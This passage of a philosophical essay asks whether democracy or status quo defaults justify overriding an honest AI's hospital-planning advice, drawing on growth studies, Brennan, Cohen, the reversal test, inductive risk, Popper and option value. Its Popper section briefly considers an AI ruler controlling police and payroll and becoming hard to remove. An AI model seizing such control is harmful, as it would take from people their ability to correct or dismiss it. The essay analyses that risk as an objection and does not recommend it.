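Here *y* is the logarithm of GDP per person in country *c* and year *t*, and *D* is 1 if the country is a democracy and 0 if it isn't. The *γ* terms account for GDP in the previous four years, including any dip. *α* covers whatever is permanently different about the country, *δ* covers whatever affected all countries that year, and *ε* is everything else. The estimate of *β* is 0.787%, the gain from one year of democracy. Most of each year's gain carries over into the next, so the gains build up to

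*β* / (1 − (*γ*<sub>1</sub> + … + *γ*<sub>4</sub>)) = 0.787% / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21%

The standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 35%. The method assumes that countries that democratise were not already on a different path from others with similar recent GDP. Acemoglu and colleagues call this assumption strong but not implausible, and two other methods gave them similar results.

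Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, objects that the model gives democracy the same effect in every country. When he lets the effect vary, it differs a good deal between countries, and the average is still positive but only about 10%. He also drops observations to check how much the results depend on a few of them. Another of Acemoglu and colleagues' estimates, based on waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries, stops being statistically significant once he drops between 3% and 7% of the data, while his own stays significant until he has dropped at least a third. *Does democracy cause growth* (2019), which pools many studies, also finds a positive effect after allowing for journals' preference for striking results, though the effect varies between regions and decades. So democracy probably helps growth on average, but the size of the effect is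 uncertain.

Two other studies are closer to the hospital case because they measure health. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) examines the introduction of voting machines in Brazil. Brazilians used to vote by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. But 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note, and officials discarded large numbers of blank or spoiled ballots. The machines showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters about mistakes. In 1998 there were too few machines for the whole country, so in most states only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. The rest got them in 2002.

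Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and just below the cutoff and found that the machines increased valid votes by more than 10% of turnout, with larger effects where more people were illiterate. He then used the timing of the switch to study policy. States where most people lived in large municipalities gained most of their additional valid votes in 1998, and the other states in 2002. Health spending followed the same timetable. Fujiwara estimates that a complete switch to machines raised the share of state budgets spent on health by 3.4 percentage points. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share of babies with a low birth weight fell by about 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 7.7%, with no clear change among more educated mothers.

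The design is clever, and it is hard to think of anything else in Brazil that would have followed the same timetable. But there are only 27 states, and four of them did not follow the rule. Without those four, the estimated fall in low-weight births stays at about 0.5 points but its standard error roughly doubles, so the fall could be due to chance. The result for health spending holds up better. Fujiwara also points out that the extra health money came from other parts of the budget, and losses there may have offset some of the gains.

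*Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2008) compares American states that gave women the vote at different times. Local public health spending rose sharply soon after women gained the vote, and it paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. The main worry is that most of the early states chose when to extend the vote, and states ready to do so may also have been ready to spend more on children's health. If so, some of the fall would have happened anyway.

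Some people also defend democracy on the ground that its results vary less than those of autocracy, so it avoids the worst disasters. The raw figures in Acemoglu and colleagues don't settle this. Investment as a share of GDP varied less among democracies (mean 23%, standard deviation 7 points) than among non-democracies (mean 22%, standard deviation 10 points), which fits the claim. But GDP per person varied more among democracies, with a standard deviation of $9,334 compared with $3,838, largely because some of them were rich. Both comparisons mix differences between countries with changes over time, so they don't show how much a single country's results would vary under each system, which is what someone worried about disaster would want to know.

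### Distrusting every estimate of this kind

The 21% gain from democracy is a counterfactual estimate, because nobody observed the GDP that these countries would have had without democratising. The findings about the 20,000 children and the healthier Brazilian babies are counterfactual estimates too. So if defenders of plan D say that nobody can know what would have happened under another policy, they can't cite these studies to show that democracy works.

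She could reply, with some justification, that the studies deserve more trust than the AI does. Argentina returned to democracy in 1983 after seven years of military rule, and its GDP since then is on record, so researchers have to estimate only the GDP it would have had under the generals. When the AI compares A with D, it has to estimate both outcomes, because neither has happened yet. Acemoglu and colleagues also published their data and stated their assumptions, which allowed Eberhardt to find weaknesses in their results. An AI's reasons for a forecast may be much harder to inspect.

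But this reply compares the reliability of two sets of estimates, so she can no longer rely on the general point that nobody can be sure. It also doesn't give her a forecast for plan D, because the growth of Argentina's economy is very weak evidence about hospital deaths.

### What the studies compare democracy with

Acemoglu and colleagues' study compares democracy with government by juntas, single parties and other human rulers whom nobody could vote out. Miller's compares an electorate that includes women with one made up only of men, and Fujiwara's compares an electorate in which poor people's ballots were counted with one in which many were not. If these findings are right, they are good reasons to oppose a coup or a literacy test, but none of the studies compares voters with a good adviser, such as an honest AI that estimates hospital deaths.

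Acemoglu and colleagues' measure of democracy combines ratings of features such as free elections and checks on the executive. Their data would count a country as a democracy whether its parliament voted for plan A on the AI's advice or chose D, so their result favours neither plan. It is more relevant to the standing procedure, because a country that let an AI overrule its parliament might lose some of what makes democracies' economies grow.

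Votes seem to have helped in Brazil and the United States because politicians spent more on services that poor people and women needed once more of them could vote effectively. This is evidence that votes change whose interests a government serves. Most of that benefit is missing from the choice between A and D, where the AI is honest and the voters agree on the goal. In a real country, an AI's owners or a health ministry might neglect the least educated patients, so that benefit would be a strong reason to keep elections.

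To compare voters' judgement with an AI's, researchers would have to put the same questions to both. The closest work is on human forecasters. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that pooled human forecasts of survey experiments were about as accurate as GPT-4's, which gives some support to the view that crowds judge well. But GPT-4 is an old model, and Vivalt found that, on the same papers, Astra made smaller errors than GPT-5.1, which is newer than GPT-4. Elections also don't pool forecasts, since a voter chooses between parties with positions on dozens of subjects and may never have thought about hospital death rates.

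If all the minister knows about D is that voters chose it after a free debate, the record of democracy might still give her a reason to lean slightly towards it. But with the earlier figures, a standard deviation of 500 for her prior and a standard error of 1,000 for the AI, she would have to start out expecting D to save 250 more lives a year than A just to be undecided after hearing the AI's estimate. No study of democratisation or suffrage gives her a reason to expect a difference that large.

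## Testing the reply that the existing system is the default

A country that can't tell which of two options is better still has to do something. Many people would say that it already has democracy and should keep it. This is a status quo default, a rule that the existing arrangement stays unless there is enough reason to change it. Someone who gives this reply can accept that the doubt applies equally to both options, because her point is that only one of them is already in place.

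In the hospital example, however, the country has to reorganise and neither A nor D is in place, so a rule in favour of existing plans would support neither. Only the practice of letting voters decide already exists. Unless D has been running for some time, the reply can only support that practice.

### Brennan's argument from caution

Jason Brennan, who advocates epistocracy, takes this reply more seriously than any other defence of democracy. In *The Conservative Argument for Democracy*, a blog post reprinting the end of chapter 8 of his book *Against Democracy* (2016), he says he can't fully answer it. Studies show how badly voters behave, and so how much epistocracy might improve on democracy, but nobody is sure how well any epistocratic scheme would work.

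Brennan connects this uncertainty with Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who attacked the French Revolution. Burkean conservatives think society is more complicated than anyone's theory of it. An institution that looks unjust may serve a useful purpose that people discover only after destroying it. Existing institutions at least have a track record, so Burkean conservatives think people should be extremely cautious about radical change. Brennan concludes that this is the best argument for democracy, which he considers unjust but perhaps too dangerous to replace.

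He also gives a reason to distrust the argument. In late 1793, a reasonable person could have concluded from the executions in France that replacing a monarchy with a democratic republic was a bad idea. The new United States was not obviously better off than it had been under British rule. Yet most monarchies have since given way to democracies, and Brennan thinks the change has been for the better overall. Epistocracy might or might not turn out the same way.

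His solution is to start small, which Burke would not have opposed. One American state, preferably a relatively uncorrupt one such as New Hampshire, could try a voter examination, and others could copy it if it worked. He warns that the case for caution can't settle the matter by itself, because "we can repeat this line of reasoning for any proposed change."

The history of democracy doesn't show how cautious to be, since the same kind of change went terribly in one decade and well in later ones. To settle that, we would need to know how often radical reforms succeed. A poor record for hospital reorganisations would count against D as well as A.

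Brennan is right to want trials, though a trial in several randomly chosen states would provide more evidence than one in New Hampshire alone. A citizen who rejects even a small trial because its outcome is uncertain prevents anyone from collecting the evidence that could change her mind.

### Survival, disruption and settled plans

In Burke's argument, survival is evidence of quality. This evidence is weaker the more often bad institutions survive. Suppose that 90% of good hospital systems last fifty years, but so do 60% of bad ones. Someone who initially thought a system equally likely to be good or bad should be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% confident that it is good after learning that it has lasted fifty years. If bad institutions last just as often as good ones, age is no evidence of quality, even for an institution that lasted for centuries, as the French monarchy did.

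It also matters what an institution had to do to survive. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, discuss a similar argument about human biology, that evolution has already given people the best traits. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors when food was scarce, but it harms people who can get sugary food at any time. Evolution also selected for having descendants, which is not the same as living well. Similarly, a system of government lasts if enough powerful people accept it, and they might accept one that runs hospitals badly.

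Transition costs are a better reason to keep what exists. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States switching to the metric system. Few people doubt that metric units are better, but the cost of switching could exceed the benefit.

Suppose plan D has been running for some years, the country will review its hospitals again in five years, and switching to A would cause a one-time total of 400 deaths while staff learned new routines. The minister has the same neutral prior as before, and the AI again estimates that A would save 1,000 more lives a year.

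| AI's standard error | Revised estimate per year | Over five years | After the 400 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +500 | +2,500 | +2,100 |
| 1,000 | +200 | +1,000 | +600 |
| 2,000 | +59 | +294 | −106 |

When switching has a cost, doubt about the AI can turn the minister against A, which it could not do when she had a neutral prior and switching was free. The more she doubts the AI, the smaller the gain she expects from switching, while the cost stays the same. At a standard error of 2,000, she should therefore keep D. This asymmetry is real, and it arises because D is already in place.

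It has limits, though. A careful AI would already have included the 400 deaths in its estimate, and subtracting them again would then count them twice. The 400 is also a forecast, so she should be as ready to doubt it as the AI's estimate. And the deaths happen once while the benefit continues, so if the review were ten years away, the gain in the last row would be about 588 lives, and she should switch.

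People also make plans around existing arrangements. Patients with chronic illnesses move house to be near a hospital, and surgeons choose where their children go to school. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, describes a case that helps show whether such habits matter in themselves. A genie offers Parliament the chance to switch Britain to driving on the right, with no expense or disruption. The road signs reverse themselves, and drivers wake up with vivid memories of having driven on the right. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left. This suggests that settled habits matter mainly because disturbing them burdens people. A government can reduce that burden by giving people notice and compensation.

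Some expectations are about the procedure itself. A party that loses an election may accept the result partly because it expects another chance in a few years. If the AI took over the decision permanently, the losers might stop cooperating. That harm would come from changing who decides, and it would not arise if voters read the AI's analysis and chose plan A themselves.

### Cohen on the value of existing things

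These reasons are all about results. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) offers another kind in *Rescuing conservatism*, where he defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He says people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it, and can also value it because of its special relation to them. He adds more briefly that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything.

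Nebel illustrates the idea with the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. Job still has reason to wish he had kept his first children.

Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, writes the bias as an inequality. If *x* exists and *y* could replace it, the replacement is justified only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

where Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* gets for being the particular valuable thing that exists. The bias is therefore not absolute, but its size is unclear. According to Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, Cohen asked readers not to expect him to say how far this truth should prevail when it conflicts with others.

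It would be odd to feel this way about plan D, since a hospital plan is valuable because it saves lives. Similarly, Nebel thinks the original Coca-Cola was not valuable for its own sake, even though its withdrawal in 1985 angered drinkers. The principle fits an old parliament better, since Nebel counts practices, traditions and institutions among the things worth preserving. But someone who defends a parliament this way is no longer appealing to humility, because Cohen's reason would apply even if everyone knew that the replacement was somewhat better. Doubt can help this defence only as it helped the argument from transition costs, by reducing the expected gain below Δ.

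Bader also points out that the bias can protect mistakes. Suppose the existing system is worth 100 points, two possible replacements are worth 108 and 112, and whichever system exists gets a bonus of 10. The country should move to the system worth 112, because the gain of 12 is more than 10, but not to the one worth 108. If it moves to the 108 system by mistake, however, that system gets the bonus, and the country should keep it because moving to the 112 system would gain only 4.

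One could avoid this by saying that a system deserves protection for its history rather than its existence. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that historical significance can explain many of Cohen's examples. A parliament that has met for three centuries would then have a claim to protection that a system adopted last year lacks. But the new system would also acquire a history if it lasted.

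### The reversal tests

People may also overrate what they have. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of customers with the more reliable service chose to keep it, and 58% of those with the cheaper, less reliable service chose to keep theirs. Fewer than 6% of each group chose the service the other group had. Some may have had good reasons, such as already owning a generator, but it is unlikely that so many in both groups happened to have the service that suited them best.

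Bostrom and Ord propose the Reversal Test to detect this bias. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would make things worse, we ask her whether decreasing it would too. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present level is better than levels on either side of it. For a quantity that varies continuously over a wide range, very few levels are local optima, where a small step in either direction makes things worse. It would be surprising if the present level happened to be one of them.

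Plans A and D are packages of measures, and a package has no opposite. To use the test, one has to pick out a quantity that plan A would change. Suppose D has been running for some years and the average surgeon does 100 operations a year. Plan A would merge surgical units and raise the average to 125. The test then runs as follows:

1. A citizen who wants to keep D says that more patients would die if surgeons did 125 operations.
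2. Someone asks her whether 80 would be better than 100.
3. If she says yes, she passes the test, but she has a reason to want a third plan instead of D.
4. If she says no, she has to explain why 100 is about right.

She might have an explanation. Perhaps surgeons tire if they operate more often and lose practice if they operate less, or the ministry has adjusted the number every year in response to death rates. She could also point to transition costs, which could justify keeping 100 even if another number would be better. But she can't just say that nobody knows what would happen at 125. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty includes the chance of unexpectedly good results, and that it favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains.

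Their Double Reversal Test adds a story in which a new drug lets many patients avoid surgery, and the average falls from 100 operations to 80. The country merges surgical units to bring the average back to 100. Years later the drug stops working, the patients return, and the average is about to rise to 125. Should the country split the units again to keep it at 100? If the citizen supported the merger but would not now reverse it, she seems to accept that 125 is better than 100. Bostrom and Ord would call this a strong but not conclusive reason to think that merging the units would have been good even without the drug.

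They think that this version already takes transition costs into account, since anyone who decides against reversing the merger will have considered them. That doesn't seem right when the transition does a lot of harm. Suppose that 125 operations would save 1,000 more lives than 100 over the life of the plan, but that merging or splitting the units would cause 1,500 deaths. Nobody would split the merged units, because that would cause 1,500 deaths and lose the 1,000 lives. But without the drug, merging them would have been a mistake, since 1,500 people would have died to save 1,000. The test works better for changes where the transition does little harm.

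The simple test can also be applied to the standing procedure. Every democracy leaves some decisions to unelected officials, such as judges. If a citizen objects to giving unelected bodies more decisions, one can ask whether she wants them to have fewer, perhaps by electing judges. If she wants neither, she has to explain why the present share is right. The test doesn't work for the AI's share if the AI has no power now, because that share can't be reduced.

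Nebel thinks that a preference for the status quo can pass the Reversal Test more often than Bostrom and Ord suppose, though he doesn't reject the test itself. Some of his reasons, such as transition costs, are familiar. Another is the effort of deciding. For example, he always cycles to a place by the same route, though there may be a better one, because rethinking the journey every time would be tiring. A country would have the same problem if it reconsidered its constitution before every budget.

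Nebel also uses Cohen's principle that if a change in either direction would damage some existing thing of value, that is a reason to oppose both changes. He calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of a change may outweigh the damage. He doesn't claim that being the status quo is itself a reason to keep something, and he gives no new argument for Cohen's principle. He also notes that the status quo sometimes preserves injustice or harm, which the principle gives no reason to keep. So a citizen who relies on the principle has to show that the existing system is valuable, which is part of the dispute.

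### Knight and Johnson on revising institutions

Brennan's example of a Burkean argument for democracy is a book by the political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson. They call their argument pragmatic, but he says that it ultimately rests on Burkean ideas. Knight and Johnson (2011), in *The Priority of Democracy*, argue that democracy should have priority when people select and reform their institutions. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

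1. People will always disagree about interests and values, and so about which institutions to have.
2. A society can organise any area of life in several ways, for example through markets, agencies, courts or votes. None of these works well unless certain conditions hold.
3. So the society needs some way of choosing between them, checking how they perform and replacing the ones that fail.
4. Democracy is well suited to this, because people who lose a vote have a reason to look for faults in whatever the majority chose, and the freedom to raise the issue again.

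In *Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy* (2013), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule says the core of Knight and Johnson's argument defends democracy as the best procedure for allocating powers among other institutions, including some that are not very democratic themselves. On this view, voters don't have to decide everything. A country could follow Knight and Johnson's advice by voting to let an AI plan its hospitals, as long as the voters could later vote to stop.

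Knight and Johnson would probably reject Brennan's label, because a Burkean trusts institutions that have evolved over generations. In *Defending The Priority of Democracy* (2013), they say there is no reason to expect institutions to emerge from the pursuit of social efficiency, because people build them to serve their own ends. They also say democracy works well only under certain conditions, so its age would not be enough to justify it. Their argument would be just as good in a country that had never held an election, where it would support radical change. They do share Burke's belief that people are fallible. Cosma Shalizi, who reviewed their book, thinks a reader could reject the entire Pragmatist tradition and still accept the book's substantive arguments about politics.

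The argument makes a positive claim about what voting does, so the symmetry objection does not apply to it, but the claim may still be false. Knight and Johnson's best example is the AIDS activists of the 1980s, who persuaded American health agencies to change how they tested drugs, without trying to take over medical research. Those activists could see that patients were dying while waiting. But voters who let an AI plan their hospitals could not see how many people would have died under the plans they would have chosen themselves, so they might keep a bad AI, or abandon a good one after a severe flu season.

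Vermeule worries that voters could use their power to abolish democracy. Knight and Johnson reply that the losers would object and press for another vote, although they accept that no institution is free of risk. This reply assumes that the losers could still get another vote, which might not be possible after an irreversible handover.

### When voters want change and the AI doesn't

So far the AI has proposed the change. Suppose instead that the voters choose to change a hospital system that has run in much the same way for forty years. Their plan closes half the country's hospitals and hands the rest to private companies. The AI advises keeping the current system, which it estimates would save 1,000 more lives a year than the voters' plan.

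A citizen who says "keep what we have" must now choose between keeping the existing policy, which favours the AI's advice, and keeping the existing procedure, which favours the voters' plan. Most of Burke's reasons apply to the policy. The hospitals have a record, closing half of them would be disruptive, and they may serve purposes nobody has noticed. Elected governments sometimes make untested changes of this kind. An adviser who told Britain's ministers in 2014 to leave the probation service alone, or at least to run a pilot, would have been giving Burkean advice to a democratic government that wanted radical change.

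The citizen can keep both defaults by saying that voters should have the last word and should use it cautiously. She should then vote against the new plan and accept the result if she loses. A constitution could combine the two defaults by requiring a special majority, say 60%, for drastic changes. But she can't use caution to defend the plan that the voters chose. To defend their right to choose it, she needs a reason that applies to voting and not to existing arrangements in general.

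### When the AI is already in charge

Suppose that an AI has chosen the country's hospital plans for forty years, with tolerable results, and that reformers want to return the decision to the voters. Every reason for keeping the existing system would then favour the AI. It has lasted, the ministry no longer employs planners, patients have arranged their lives around its decisions, and some citizens may have grown fond of it. Anyone who thinks other countries should keep their elections because they already have them would have to accept that this country should keep its AI.

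Gibbons (2025), in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, makes a similar point about epistocracy. He starts from Ingham and Wiens's objection that selecting people for their knowledge may also select for bias, so nobody has reason to expect better decisions from them. Gibbons replies that the same reasoning applies to giving power to anyone else. People may care about their own interests but not know which policies serve them. A more diverse electorate may also be more polarised. Young voters have a greater stake in the distant future but may be less mature.

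So if people lived in an epistocracy, the objection would count against moving to democracy. Gibbons concludes that which systems people have reason to take seriously is "hostage to contingent facts" about which ones happen to prevail. The objection would also have counted against one argument for women's suffrage, that electorates including women would make better decisions. Nobody had Miller's evidence about child mortality before women could vote.

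One reply is that democracy has a good record. Gibbons accepts that it does, but says this doesn't show whether empowering a particular group in a particular setting would improve decisions. That is reasonable, but it concerns only how well the newly empowered people would judge. Votes can also improve results by changing whose interests politicians serve, as they seem to have done in Brazil and the United States. The reformers could make the same argument if the AI had been neglecting some of its patients. They could also appeal to fairness, although Gibbons thinks good results can sometimes outweigh the intrinsic value of democracy.

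The existing system is not purely democratic. In *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, Gibbons defends what he calls conservative epistocratic institutions, which give power to people with expertise and have a record of doing better than more democratic alternatives. His examples come mostly from the economist Garett Jones, who argues that countries with independent central banks tend to have lower inflation and fewer financial crises, and that appointed city treasurers manage money better than elected ones. Gibbons does not vouch for Jones's reading of the data, and cities that appoint their treasurers might also be better run in other ways, which could explain the difference. But treating the existing system as the default protects the central bank's independence as well as elections.

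Gibbons counts an option as "conservative" because of the evidence about it, not because it is small or gradual, so the class of conservative options can grow. If many countries set up councils of experts and the councils did well, it would become less risky for another country to set one up. Similarly, if regions chosen by lot let an AI plan their hospitals and fewer patients died there than elsewhere, a cautious minister in another country would have less reason to refuse to do the same.

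### When the reply succeeds

The default can give a good reason to keep plan D, or to keep the decision with voters, if its defender meets four conditions:

- She says what is in place. If she means the policy, the default may favour the AI's advice, and if she means the procedure, it may favour a reckless plan.
- She gives a reason for keeping it, such as the cost of switching or evidence that worse systems tend to fail, and does not count the same cost twice.
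- The reason is large enough. A cost of 400 deaths was enough to keep D when the expected gain was 294 lives, but not when it was 1,000.
- She accepts the same reason when it protects something she dislikes, including an established AI, or explains what else is different about democracy.

Brennan's small trials would test the second and third conditions. A citizen who refuses the trials is treating the default as a fixed rule and no longer as a response to doubt.

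## Testing the reply that one kind of mistake costs more

A citizen can give up the status quo default and still refuse plan A because she thinks one mistake would do more harm than the other (asymmetric error costs). Wrongly following the AI might be a disaster, while wrongly refusing it might only be a missed opportunity.

*Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency departments accept a very high rate of false alarms in order to miss as few heart attacks as possible. A doctor who admits someone with a 5% chance of having a heart attack knows that the patient is probably fine. She admits him because wrongly sending him home would be far worse than giving him a night of needless tests. Similarly, the citizen thinks the AI may well be right, but she doesn't want the country to risk following it if it's wrong.

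### How unequal the costs must be

Suppose that wrongly following the AI costs *a*, wrongly refusing it costs *d*, and the chance that the AI is right about which plan is better is *p*. If the country follows the AI, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. If it refuses, the expected cost is *pd*. It should keep plan D when

(1 − *p*)*a* > *pd*

which rearranges to

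*p* < *a* / (*a* + *d*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If *a* is three times *d*, it is 75%. For the doctor, a needless admission is the less serious mistake, so her threshold is low. A 5% chance of a heart attack is enough to admit a patient if missing one is more than 19 times as bad as a needless night in hospital.

When the AI's standard error was 1,000 lives, the minister gave plan A a 67% chance of being better, so *a* would have to be about twice *d* to justify keeping D. When the standard error was 2,000, the chance was 55%, and *a* would have to be only about 1.2 times *d*. Doubting the AI therefore reduces the inequality needed to defend D, but it does not make *a* larger than *d*. If the two are equal, a minister with a neutral prior should follow the AI however much she doubts it, because her doubt never lowers A's chance of being better below 50%.

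The citizen also has to say roughly how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the example of a patient at risk of an illness. Aggressive treatment prevents the illness better than watching and waiting, but it has side effects. To choose between them, the doctor needs to know how bad the illness and the side effects are, not just that each choice has a drawback.

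Someone making this reply can easily count the same harm twice. The minister's revised estimate for plan A is +200 lives a year, with a standard deviation of 447. If A is the better plan, it saves about 440 lives a year on average, which is the mean of the part of the bell curve above zero. If A is the worse plan, it loses about 290, the mean of the part below zero. Wrongly refusing the AI therefore loses more lives on average than wrongly following it, and the threshold is 290 / (290 + 440), or about 40%. Treating this as a new argument for A would be double counting, because the two averages only restate the revised estimate (0.67 × 440 − 0.33 × 290 is about 200).

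To justify keeping D, the citizen needs a harm that the estimate leaves out. Wrongly choosing A would have to do extra harm worth about 610 lives a year, which would raise *a* from 290 to about 900. As with transition costs, she can't add deaths that the AI has already counted. She also can't add harms such as higher taxes, because the plans are assumed to differ only in deaths. The most plausible harm left is that the country might be unable to correct its mistake.

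### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk", the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, to discuss cases where one mistake is more serious than another. Rudner (1953) had already made the main argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. No evidence proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

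Rudner's point supports the citizen's way of reasoning, but it applies equally to the claim that D is better and the claim that A is better. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how either kind of mistake could do harm in a related case, a scientific challenge to predict people's life outcomes. If researchers wrongly concluded that these outcomes are hard to predict, governments might settle for less effective policies. If researchers wrongly concluded that they are easy to predict, governments might expect too much of algorithms, harm the people they meant to help and waste public money.

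An honest AI arguably doesn't have to accept or reject a hypothesis. It can report a 67% chance and let the minister decide whether that is enough. Rudner replies that reporting 67% means accepting the hypothesis that the chance is 67%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. This reply is not very convincing, because the AI can also report how unsure it is about the 67%, and an error of a few points matters only if the figure is close to the minister's threshold.

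Douglas (2000) gives a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Scientists risk error well before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results, and the people who use their advice never see many of these choices. For example, researchers use animals to test whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer. If they set a strict standard of statistical significance, they are less likely to blame dioxins for cancers that would have occurred anyway, but more likely to miss cancers that dioxins caused. To reduce both errors, they need a better test, such as one with more animals.

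The hospital AI might face the same choice when it checks whether longer ambulance journeys killed patients in earlier reorganisations. It will tend to overstate how many lives A would save by merging hospitals if it ignores any effect that fails a strict test, but with a loose test it may blame mergers for deaths they didn't cause. The minister should ask for the estimate under both tests. Otherwise the AI may already have made an allowance for one kind of mistake, and she will unknowingly add a second allowance.

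### Popper on removing bad rulers

Karl Popper built a theory of democracy around correcting mistakes. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he says that Plato caused lasting confusion by asking who should rule. People naturally answer "the wisest" or "the best", but nobody can count on getting wise rulers. Popper would rather ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. He calls a government a democracy if people can remove it without bloodshed, for example in an election, and a tyranny if they can remove it only by a successful revolution.

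In *From the archives*, an article for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) denies that majorities are even usually right. His argument for democracy depends on what voters can do about a bad government, not on how well they choose policies, so the symmetry objection doesn't apply to it. He would rather accept a bad policy in a democracy, as long as people can work peacefully to change it, than live under a wise and benevolent tyrant.

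This counts against the AI only if voters could not dismiss it. If parliament lets an AI plan the hospitals but can take the job back by an ordinary vote, the country is still a democracy in Popper's sense. His argument also does not favour D over A, since voters can remove a government that adopts either plan.

But an AI ruler might be harder to remove than a human one. Popper observed that even the most powerful tyrant depends on his secret police and hangmen, and has to make concessions to keep their support. He thought nobody could have absolute power as long as no one man was strong enough to dominate everyone else. An AI that ran the police and the payroll through other software would need far fewer people to obey it.

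Popper said that the goodness of democracy may be doubtful but the evil of dictatorship is certain. He was thinking of human dictators, so his confidence doesn't carry over to AI. Even for human autocracies, the figures don't settle whether results vary more than in democracies. Popper also thought dictatorship was evil partly because even a benevolent dictator takes away everyone else's responsibility. A flawless AI ruler would do that too, so this part of his case against dictatorship isn't about how much harm mistakes do.

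Elections also correct mistakes only if voters notice them. Popper thinks people who have lived under a government are at least partly qualified to judge it, though he admits they often judge wrongly. Voters would notice a famine, but they might not notice an extra 1,000 hospital deaths a year when the usual number is about 60,000.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists have a way to calculate the value of being able to correct a mistake. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a piece of land when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be in its natural state. The owner can still build next year if she waits, but she can't restore the land once she has built. Waiting has extra value, called option value, because she can use whatever she learns in the meantime.

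Suppose a country will exist for two periods. AI rule has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 in each period and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10 in each, compared with 0 for democracy. One period of AI rule is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. But if the country learns the truth before the second period, it will have AI rule in that period only if the AI is good, so the second period is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

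| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt AI rule for good | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, and learn the truth | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Try AI rule, learn the truth, then decide | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The option value is the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, which is 6 − 2 = 4. If *V* is the value of AI rule in the second period and E stands for the average,

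option value = E[max(*V*, 0)] − max(E[*V*], 0)

In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) proves that option value is never negative. The intuition is that someone who has learned more can still do whatever she would have done otherwise. He also shows that option value doesn't depend on risk aversion. The calculation above doesn't assume risk aversion either, since it only adds up averages and treats a loss of 10 as being as bad as a gain of 10 is good.

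The threshold formula gives the same result. A country that permanently adopts a bad AI loses 10 in each of the two periods, or 20 in all. A country that waits and learns that the AI was good loses only the 10 it could have gained in the first period. So *a* is 20, *d* is 10, and the threshold is 20/30, or about 67%. The chance that the AI is good is only 60%, so waiting is better than adopting AI rule permanently. If there were ten periods and the country learned after the first whether the AI was good, *a* would be 100, *d* would still be 10, and the threshold would be 91%.

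Irreversibility can therefore make one mistake worse than the other even when good and bad AI rule differ from democracy by the same amount. The option value also depends on doubt. It would be 0 if the minister were certain about the AI, and it is largest, at 5, when the chance is 50%. This favours keeping a choice open, but it gives no reason to think that the voters judge hospital plans well.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the country learns something from it. Otherwise it is the worst choice in the table, even worse than adopting AI rule permanently. If no other country or region is trying AI rule, the country may learn little by waiting and will have to run its own trial.

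Learning is harder than the example suggests, because nobody can observe the difference directly. Suppose that after one period the evidence is correct only 80% of the time. A country that waits and then follows the evidence adopts a good AI with probability 0.6 × 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.2. Waiting is then worth 4.8 − 0.8 = 4, no more than adopting AI rule permanently. If the evidence is less reliable, waiting is worth less than 4.

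The country also has to be able to end the trial. If there is a chance *r* that it could not get rid of a bad AI, the trial is worth 8 − 4*r*, which is less than the 6 from waiting and learning if *r* is above 50%. Reversibility is usually a matter of degree. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, points out that people can sometimes regrow a forest after farmers clear it, though its ecology will be different. Similarly, a ministry that has dismissed its hospital planners could hire new ones, but they would need years to become as good.

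Estimates of how much option value matters vary a lot. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing early came to more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. We can infer little about AI rule from either result, except that "it might be irreversible" could be a weak reason or a very strong one.

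### Whether human control is irreversible too

Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry about irreversibility with a parallel:

1. One could argue that leaving power in human hands is irreversible, so we shouldn't do it unless we are sure that it is for the best.
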